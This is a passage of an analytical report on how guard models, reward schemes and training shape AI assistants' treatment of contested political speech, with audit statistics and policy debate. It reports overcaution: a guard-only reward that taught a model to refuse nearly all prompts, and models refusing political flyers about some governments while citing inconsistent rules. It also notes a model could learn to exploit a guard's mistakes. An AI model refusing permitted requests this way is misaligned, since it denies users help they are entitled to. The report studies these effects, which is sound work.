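| Shutterstock list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| Shutterstock list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| Shutterstock list and Llama Guard 3 | 0.25 |

Qwen3Guard agreed more with a filter based on a list of sexual words than with Llama Guard 3, another guard model. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model. The guard models' different taxonomies partly explain why they disagree with each other. On sentences that no filter flagged, 69% of Llama Guard 3's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned "representation and toxicity".

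None of the four filters screens for political content, but Qwen3Guard does. "Politically sensitive topics" made up 22.8% of its unsafe verdicts on the sentences that passed every filter, counting "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. That is at most about 1% of those sentences, since no guard model flagged more than 10,800 of them. One sentence that passed every filter accused the Democrats of letting in huge numbers of foreigners under the guise of asylum to gain voters. All three guard models classified it as unsafe. An assistant trained on text that passed these filters would learn that the claim exists, but a guard model might then stop it from discussing the claim. If the developer also used the guard models to filter the training text, the assistant might not learn about the claim.

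Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 flagged mentions of some identities far more often than others. Among sentences that a filter had already flagged, Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of those that mentioned transgender people and 44% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% and 22%, respectively. Both also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26% for other regions.

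Stranisci and colleagues call this over-flagging, but a guard model can flag sentences about one group more often without making more mistakes about that group. The Shutterstock list caught 99% of the Central American sentences, so almost all contained a sexual term. Many may have been pornographic advertisements, which a guard model could flag correctly. The percentages also exclude sentences that passed the filters, so they don't show how often a guard model flags an ordinary mention of a transgender person or a Guatemalan.

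Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. They cited politics more often as a reason to keep a sentence (54 times, to preserve a viewpoint) than to remove one (17 times, for slanted framing). But the researchers had picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the percentages aren't error rates for all flagged text. The students were also judging what belongs in a model's training data, and that standard is more permissive than the one for what an assistant should say. For instance, they favoured keeping an escort advertisement so that sex workers would remain represented in the data.

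The audit didn't train any models, so the effect on assistants is an inference. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier research that found filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to produce unsafe text but also lowered its benchmark scores. The filtering method probably matters a lot for a slogan, because a word list that includes the slogan removes both a movement's leaflet and the newspaper article that criticises it, leaving the assistant without either side of the dispute.

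### Rewarding answers with Qwen3Guard

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard to score answers from a small assistant, Qwen3-4B, and compared two scoring rules.

Under the guard-only rule, an answer received 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the answer and the reasoning before it "safe", and 0 if it labelled either one "controversial" or "unsafe". The hybrid rule added a helpfulness score, h, from a second model. An unsafe answer received the lower of −10 and h, a refusal received the lower of −5 and h, and any other answer received h.

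The table shows results with the model's optional reasoning mode turned off. Two models other than Qwen3Guard judged safety, because an assistant trained to satisfy Qwen3Guard's safety checks might have learned to exploit its mistakes. Answer quality is the win rate on a general test of assistants.

| Training | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
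| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The guard-only reward taught the model to refuse almost everything on the safety test, which contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. Yet its answer quality fell by only one point, so it evidently still answered ordinary questions. It had learned to refuse anything that resembled a risky prompt, which could easily include a request about a banned organisation.

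The scoring rules explain the difference. Suppose Qwen3Guard would flag 20% of full answers to a political question. Under the guard-only rule, a full answer earns 0.8 on average and a refusal earns 1, so refusing is always the better choice. Under the hybrid rule, suppose an unflagged answer has a helpfulness score of 2. A full answer then earns 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 on average, which is better than the −5 for a refusal. Refusing becomes the better choice only when Qwen3Guard would flag more than 58% of the answers.

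With the hybrid reward, the model usually gave a safe answer. When asked how a character in a thriller might stage a grandmother's fatal fall, it discussed motive and suspense but left out the method, which is an improvement on a blanket refusal. The measured gain in safety depends on the judge, since WildGuard rated about 2% of the model's answers unsafe and Qwen3-235B about 13%.

The experiment didn't test political speech, and all its training prompts were harmful. The hybrid formula also doesn't make clear whether a "controversial" answer counts as unsafe. If it does, the assistant also learns from Qwen3Guard's political false positives. If training made an assistant reluctant to write a statement in the voice of Taiwan's president, a Taiwanese newspaper couldn't undo that by running the guard model in loose mode.

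### How a reward model settles disagreement

Human judgments can supply the reward as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score u that predicts their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(people prefer a to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Developers then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effect of hidden context, which is information that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often people prefer an answer to each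 alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

In the Borda count, another old voting rule, each voter ranking three options gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet that uses a disputed slogan. The assistant can comply, write the leaflet but add context about how other people understand the slogan, or refuse. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank complying first, adding context second and refusing last. The other 40 rank adding context first, refusing second and complying last.

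| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add context | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Comply | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Refuse | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Adding context gets the highest score when a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to the 100 annotators' preferences, although 60 of them prefer plain compliance to it. The scores are 1.55 for adding context, 1.24 for complying and 0 for refusing. These scores predict that 58% of people would choose added context over compliance, but only 40% do. The prediction is wrong because no single set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

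With refusal among the options, compliance would win only if the first group made up more than two thirds of the pool. If the developer had never offered refusal, compliance would have won 60 to 40. Including refusal therefore changes the winner, even though it is nobody's first choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related weakness, that adding answers similar to existing ones can change which answer wins. The candidate answers a developer shows annotators can thus influence how an assistant handles politics, even if the annotators' opinions stay the same.

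Annotators can also gain by lying. If 21 of the 60 who want compliance falsely rank added context last, the total for added context falls to 119 and compliance wins with 120. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive. Organised annotators with a political aim could exploit it, though they would need to know roughly how everyone else was voting.

The compromise isn't obviously bad, since adding context is nobody's last choice, while compliance is the last choice of 40 people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which many people would want from an assistant that serves the public. My objection is that a developer can adopt this rule without deciding to. The reward model outputs one number per answer, so the developer sees that added context scored highest but not that a majority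 preferred something else.

The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot gives advice on university admissions, and most of its users are well off. These users slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, although a few students badly need the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit. Giving more weight to strong preferences is risky in politics, because it would reward the most extreme annotators.

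These results depend on how developers collect the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does follow the majority on each pair of answers if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Majority rule would favour plain compliance in the example. But the paper also cites a result that large pools of annotators almost always contain a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another B to C and another C to A. No ranking can satisfy all three majorities, so majority rule wouldn't always produce a ranking for the developer to use.

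Hidden context measurably affects reward models trained on real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, the model trained only on helpfulness data scored a harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness data and 25% for the model trained on both.

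As a remedy, they had the model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, then judged each answer by the low end of its range. This cut the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method penalises answers that some annotators would score very low. That works well against bomb instructions, but on contested politics it could favour bland answers that nobody objects to.

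### Blocking at run time

A guard model can also change an assistant's behaviour without any retraining. The Qwen Team connected the word-by-word version of Qwen3Guard to Qwen3-4B. When the guard flagged something, the system deleted the last part of the answer and prompted the assistant to take a safer approach, up to five times. The share of answers that Qwen3-235B classified as safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, almost the same as after training with the hybrid reward. Rated quality also rose, but the process added an average delay of about 70 tokens (words or parts of words).

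Outsiders cannot easily tell a guard model's block from the assistant's own refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates refusals by their form. An error refusal is an error message from the application, and a canned refusal is identical text returned for clearly different prompts. Both probably come from a moderation rule outside the assistant. The remaining refusals vary in wording and come from the assistant itself. The method is sensible and easy to apply, but an assistant could also learn to repeat a stock phrase, and a system that deletes and rewrites answers would produce neither error messages nor identical text.

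### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

In July 2026 the Oversight Board published a test of ten models from six companies. It chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each jurisdiction, it requested a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each of a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government as a whole. It also requested opinions and material about violence. The Board repeated every request five times and sent them all in English from Australia.

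The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about permissive governments and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The Board also counted neutral or flattering flyers as refusals. After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive governments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so there is almost certainly a gap, but its size is very uncertain.

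The average hides large differences between models. Companies have since released newer versions of most of them.

| Model | Refusals, permissive | Refusals, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Models justified some refusals with rules they didn't apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, and wrote in one refusal that it couldn't criticise any specific political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting its king, which doesn't apply in Australia. The Board warns that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

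The study can't identify what caused the gap, so it does not show that classifiers are responsible. The Board had switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters and received no errors marked as moderation, so those filters probably didn't cause it. Biased training text, later training, deliberate company rules or a mixture of these could have. A classifier might have filtered the training text or scored the models' practice answers, but the Board tested only the finished models.

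Models might also refuse because they are trained to protect users, and handing out a flyer against the Thai king can lead to prison. The opinion questions offer some support for this. When models advised against protesting a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. But refusing for this reason still denies help to a demonstrator in Brisbane, who can legally hand out the same flyer.

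Local law alone doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it and only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. Perhaps the model had learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject. Some of the labels behind the Board's Taiwan figures are probably wrong, because those figures show Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25% of requests there, while in the main results it refused nothing. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are consistent.

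Governments can also influence a model through its training text, before any developer filters it. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a *Nature* study from May 2026 in which researchers asked chatbots the same questions in different languages. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it generally isn't considered one, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots. Because the Board asked its questions only in English, its results can't show how much this effect contributes.

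### Telling safety refusals from political censorship

A refusal that prevents harm may read the same as one that suppresses a political subject. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to tell the two apart by removing the potentially harmful request and keeping the subject. They built 3,600 political prompts, half from tweets withheld or removed in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, and half by adapting prompts that are sensitive in China to six countries, including France and the United States. For each prompt they also wrote a mild version, "Can you answer questions about...", followed by the prompt's topics. They counted any refusal of the mild version as censorship.

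| Model | Refused the original | Refused the mild version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1 actively censor. Their evidence is reasonable for DeepSeek R1 but weak for Llama. Llama gave irrelevant or meaningless replies to 87% of the mild prompts, and the researchers left these out when they calculated its refusal rate. It refused only 3.5% of all the mild prompts.

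The mild version could also make censorship look rarer than it is, because a model could agree to answer questions about Tibetan independence and then refuse the first one. A model that accepts the mild version but refuses the original isn't necessarily refusing for safety reasons. A better comparison would change only the country in the request, as the Board did, and use countries where the user faces similar risks.

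Yadav and colleagues also mathematically removed the concept of politics from Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation of the prompts. The model's refusal rate fell from 63% to 15%, which suggests that the political subject caused many of the refusals. The removal may also have damaged the model in other ways, since the same procedure left Llama Guard 3 unable to function.

Research on models' internals suggests that training after pretraining often changes a model's answers more than the information it has learned. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training. The trained model still represented the difference between partisan positions internally, but that representation no longer drove its answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined political censorship in nine open-weight models. In most of the models tested, removing an internal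 signal for political sensitivity ended the censorship and produced accurate answers, so those facts can't have been filtered out of the training text.

The same paper found that censorship can continue after refusals disappear. For example, a model might answer a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre with the government's account. The test by Yadav and colleagues would count that answer as compliance.

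## What standard to train toward when people disagree

A model that describes the Tiananmen Square massacre in the Chinese government's terms may be doing what its developer intended. If so, anyone who calls the answer wrong is applying a different standard. An AI system's alignment target is the standard its developers train it to meet. For contested political speech, the five main candidates are the judgment of a representative public, extra weight for the groups that the speech targets, human rights standards, equal treatment of opposing sides, and rules made by a fair public process.

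### The judgment of a representative public

Somebody's opinion always decides what a classifier learns, and a random sample of the public at least gives everyone an equal say. Outsiders can check the result by repeating the survey. With 1,000 randomly chosen people, the share who call a slogan harmful will usually be within three percentage points of the share in the whole population. If a developer instead hires whoever is available, the pool may be skewed and the result can be wrong by any amount.

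But majorities can be wrong too, especially about unpopular minorities. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, so a representative panel might have labelled a leaflet defending such marriages as harmful. David Rozado and Philip Tetlock write, in a 2026 article quoted in Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments* (2026), that even a representative group of raters will probably reproduce the "prevailing norms, assumptions, and biases" of its society at that moment.

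Defenders can reply that people often tolerate speech they dislike, as Kumar and colleagues found, so a developer could ask people whether speech should be removed instead of whether it is harmful. The developer could also repeat the survey as opinions change. Neither step helps a minority that most people want to silence. The sample also has to represent a particular population, and there is no obvious choice for an assistant with users in Taiwan, Turkey and Texas.

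### Extra weight for the groups that the speech targets

Members of a targeted group may recognise a threat that others miss, and they suffer most if the classifier lets it through. But if the group is small, its answers barely change the result in a representative sample. Suppose a group makes up 3% of the population, and 80% of its members call a slogan harmful, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall, 41% call it harmful, so a classifier with a threshold of 50% lets the slogan through. If the group's answers carry half the total weight, the share rises to 60% and the classifier flags the slogan. Chen and Lee found a similar disadvantage for LGB users when they simulated representative teams of moderators.

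It is hard to decide whom the speech targets. Some Hindus hear "Hindu nationalism is a menace" as an attack on them, while some Indian Muslims would see removing the statement as an attempt to silence them. A group with extra votes could use them to block criticism of its leaders. Its members may also disagree with each other, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs.

A developer can partly answer this objection by separating what a phrase means from what the rule should be. It could give Jewish raters extra weight on whether "go back to Poland" is a threat, and give all raters equal weight on whether the company should remove such threats. This would use the group's knowledge without giving it a veto over the rule. The developer would still have to choose which groups get extra weight. A record of violence or discrimination against a group is a better reason to include it than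 how strongly its members take offence.

### Human rights standards

If 90% of a country's people wanted to ban jokes about their king, a classifier trained on their judgments would flag the jokes. Human rights law protects political criticism even when most people dislike it. Courts and other bodies have also published decades of reasoning about where that protection ends, which no opinion survey provides.

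In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) highlights the Oversight Board's term "censorship-by-proxy", which refers to assistants applying a repressive government's speech restrictions to users in free countries. The Board wants AI companies to publish policies on government demands that conflict with human rights law.

A fair objection to the human rights test is that people who apply it can reach opposite verdicts, as the Board's members did over posts that say only "from the river to the sea". States also disagree. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires them to prohibit advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement, but the United States ratified the treaty with a reservation to that article.

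The test is much clearer for cases that aren't borderline. It protects a flyer that insults a president, but not a call to burn down an occupied hotel. A developer could therefore use human rights as an outer limit on the other targets. A majority could then decide how an assistant handles a rude slogan, but not that nobody may criticise the government. Most borderline slogans fall within that limit and would need another method.

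### Equal treatment and paired-prompt tests

Equal treatment is attractive because the developer doesn't have to decide which side is right. Someone who considers a slogan harmful can still see that blocking it while allowing the other side's equivalent is unfair. Outsiders can also test for equal treatment without access to the company's training data.

The usual method is a paired-prompt test. An evaluator asks for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and, in a separate conversation, one defending the Republicans', then compares the two answers. The same test works for a classifier, with slogans in place of requests.

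Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The tasks ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the two answers had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

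Anthropic also found that Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and refused 5% of the time, compared with 31% and 9% for Llama 4. The test conditions weren't quite the same for all models, because the Claude models had a system prompt (standing instructions) telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

Anthropic's model was also grading competitors' models, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because two graders who each approved a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

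OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead scores each answer separately. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with slants from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A GPT-5 model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores for o3 and GPT-4o, two older models, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most.

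Scoring answers separately can miss a double standard that appears only when they are compared, while comparing them can miss a problem they share, such as two equally inflammatory essays. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, almost 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

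### Training a model to be consistent

By 2026 researchers were using paired prompts to look for subtler differences. For *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as Obama and Reagan or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models to praise and criticise each one. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long indictment of Christianity, but when asked for the same about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

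The researchers scored the answers in two ways. For "sentiment consistency", a judge model compared the two answers in a pair, looking for 38 techniques such as cherry-picking facts for one side. For "helpfulness consistency", it rated how helpful each answer was. They also ran the models on Anthropic's pairs.

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
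|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 looks even-handed on one test of equal treatment but does poorly on another, so a company could truthfully advertise either result. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, far below the 96% that Anthropic reported for Grok 4, but the models and set-ups differed, so the gap may not entirely reflect a real decline.

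"Helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name because the judge rates each answer alone and the researchers average the ratings. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would score 50%, the same as one that half-helps both.

To train Qwen3-14B, the researchers used reinforcement learning with about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, another model first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer to serve as anchors. The reward for a new answer y was

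r(y) = r_bias(y) × r_help(y)

The bias score is highest when the answer falls midway between the anchors, and the helpfulness score is highest when the answer is substantive. Multiplying the two keeps the reward for evasive answers low. Suppose, hypothetically, that a balanced but evasive answer scores 1 for bias and 0.1 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.1 out of a possible 1, whereas adding the scores would have given it 1.1 out of 2. For the other half of the prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

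The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test is the best evidence that the training worked, because the test prompts were very different from the training prompts. Instructions alone were less effective than training. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness fell by about as much.

The result still depends on the anchors. If the model that wrote them made the right-leaning answers milder than the left-leaning ones, the "balanced" midpoint would sit to the left. Phan and colleagues checked for this but didn't test anchors written by people. They also note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. If 80% of the public agrees with one party on a question, few people hold the view halfway between the parties.

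### Choosing the pairs

An auditor can change the result of a paired test by changing the pairs. Suppose an assistant fulfills 90% of requests for essays praising socialism, 90% for capitalism, 70% for communism and 20% for fascism. Pairing socialism with capitalism shows no tilt, pairing communism with fascism shows a 50-point tilt to the left, and pairing communism with capitalism shows a 20-point tilt to the right.

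Phan and colleagues treat Islam as a left-coded topic and Christianity as a right-coded one. This makes some sense in American politics, but in Turkey, Islam is more closely associated with the conservative governing party. The researchers acknowledge that their topics reflect Western and especially American debates. Countries with many parties raise a further problem, because ten parties make 45 pairs, and a model could treat both parties equally in some pairs but not in others.

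Symmetry also fails when the evidence favors one side. An assistant that presented equally strong cases for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead its users. Phan and colleagues say their method applies only to positions that left and right contest, not to consensus positions, but somebody has to decide which positions have consensus.

Similar posts can also pose different threats. During the 2024 riots in Britain, a poster giving a time and place for an anti-immigration gathering could send people to burn a hotel. A poster with the same layout for a pro-refugee vigil carried much less risk. Treating the two alike would mean removing the vigil poster or leaving up the dangerous one.

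Defenders of equal treatment can answer that the same rule should apply to the same facts, so the fair comparison is with a pro-refugee poster in a week when pro-refugee crowds were burning buildings. This definition is better, but it loses much of the original appeal because the auditor now has to judge facts and risks, which the two camps may well disagree about.

### Rules made by a fair public process

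People can accept a rule they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it, which is largely why losing parties accept election results. A public process for writing a classifier's rules could therefore give them a legitimacy that neither a company nor a survey of reactions to individual posts can provide. Participants would also write general principles before knowing which side each one will help.

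The best-known example is the collective constitution that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, published in October 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population, what rules an AI assistant should follow. Participants used the online platform Polis to contribute 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on each other's statements. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles, called a constitution, and trained a model on it.

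Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they vote. The organisers favoured statements with support in every group, using a score that roughly multiplies the groups' shares of agreement. Suppose group A has 60 participants and group B has 40. If 90% of A and 30% of B agree with one statement, and 60% of each group agree with another, the first has more overall support (66% to 60%), but the second has the higher Polis score, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

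About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's. The two models did about equally well at language and maths and had similar political leanings. The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on rules from the public, though only for one country and a small model.

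A process like this has the most trouble with contested politics. The groups disagreed about whether the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so both proposed statements failed. A developer deciding how to treat a disputed slogan would have needed answers to questions like these. The organisers also had considerable influence, since they chose whom to invite, removed some statements and reworded others for training.

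Supporters can point out that the organisers published these choices, so critics can repeat the exercise with different ones. A longer process might also work better. Phan and colleagues suggest training towards the preferences of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people deliberate before recommending policy. They mention a method that simulates the assembly with language models, which would be cheap but would lack the legitimacy of a real assembly because no citizens would have taken part.

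### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The two companies' published rules come closest to equal treatment, with exceptions for facts and serious harm. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Claude should behave somewhat like a judge or civil servant who serves people across political divides. By default, it should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer its own political opinions. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state it plainly and avoid false balance. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training data.

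Businesses that build on Claude can change many of these defaults. According to its 2025 evaluation, Anthropic had also trained models since early 2024 to avoid rhetoric that people could use for political ads or propaganda. A model that did this would refuse to write a campaign leaflet for any party, so it would pass a test of equal treatment but be little use to campaigners. The evaluation's list of desired behaviour is more permissive, since Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

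OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank a user's. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule headings of the February 2025 version. Under two of these rules, the assistant should assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum. Both are user-level rules, which a user can override, so someone who wants a one-sided leaflet can ask for one. Stricter rules forbid targeted manipulation of political views, support for violent extremist agendas and hateful content about protected groups. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation used the same principle of objectivity.

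### The US government's neutrality rules

In July 2025 President Trump made neutrality a condition of selling language models to the federal government. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires models to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

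Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the president justifying the order by saying Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order itself gives better evidence, such as an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But the only ideology it names as an example of dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), with no conservative equivalent.

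Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the budget office's instructions to agencies, repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must collect basic documents from vendors and may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. They may ask which outputs a vendor's safety filters restrict and whether a reseller has added classifiers. The answers could reveal a biased guard model that a test of the assistant alone would miss. The instructions expire after two years unless the office extends them. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) applied them to the department's contracts in May 2026.

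On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a draft policy statement that would go further and also apply to AI companies' private customers. The FTC (2026) says a company may deceive consumers if it distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological aims. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the theory is that companies promise, openly or implicitly, to pursue the goals users state or expect. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides a Colorado AI law where the two conflict. The comment period closed on 31 July. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of FTC guidance.

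Supporters see hidden influence as an ordinary consumer problem. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that people increasingly rely on chatbots' answers without checking the sources and can't see what shaped those answers. The think tank calls the proposal an important step but wants it to cover foreign propaganda too, with labels on answers that rely heavily on hostile governments' media.

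Groups that often disagree with each other opposed the FTC's proposal. The free-enterprise Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026) accuses the agency of acting as a "Federal Truth Commission". The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that correcting discrimination makes a system less accurate. Calvert adds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical.

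Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make the fullest legal case. They accept that the government may be free to choose the models it buys, but argue that punishing private companies for insufficient accuracy would violate the First Amendment, much as a federal accuracy rule for newspapers would. A later administration could use the same power against what models write about climate science or vaccines. They also argue that developers have no unaltered, neutral model to return to, because training an assistant always involves choosing which answers to prefer.

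The FTC's focus on undisclosed aims partly answers that last argument, since a company can disclose its choices without being neutral. The critics reply that mandatory disclaimers would force companies to speak. Neither argument settles how to label a contested slogan. The critics say accuracy is a clear idea for a medical classifier, where a diagnosis is right or wrong. There is no comparable correct answer against which to check a slogan's labels. A regulator could check whether a company disclosed its rule on the slogan, but not whether the rule was accurate.

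### One slogan under five targets

Suppose a user asks an assistant to design a protest banner reading "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free", and gives no other information. The guard model has to allow or block the request.

| Target | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Representative public | Could differ by country | Whose public the developer surveys |
| Extra weight for targeted groups | Probably block if Jewish raters get the weight, probably allow if Palestinian raters do | Which group counts as the target |
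| Human rights | Allow, on the Oversight Board majority's reasoning | Whether an ambiguous phrase gets the benefit of the doubt |
| Equal treatment | The same verdict as for the Israeli equivalent | Which slogan is the equivalent |
| Public process | Probably no agreed rule | What happens when the groups can't agree |

The US House of Representatives condemned the phrase, but a survey of Americans could give a different result, and a survey in Ireland or Germany could give yet another.

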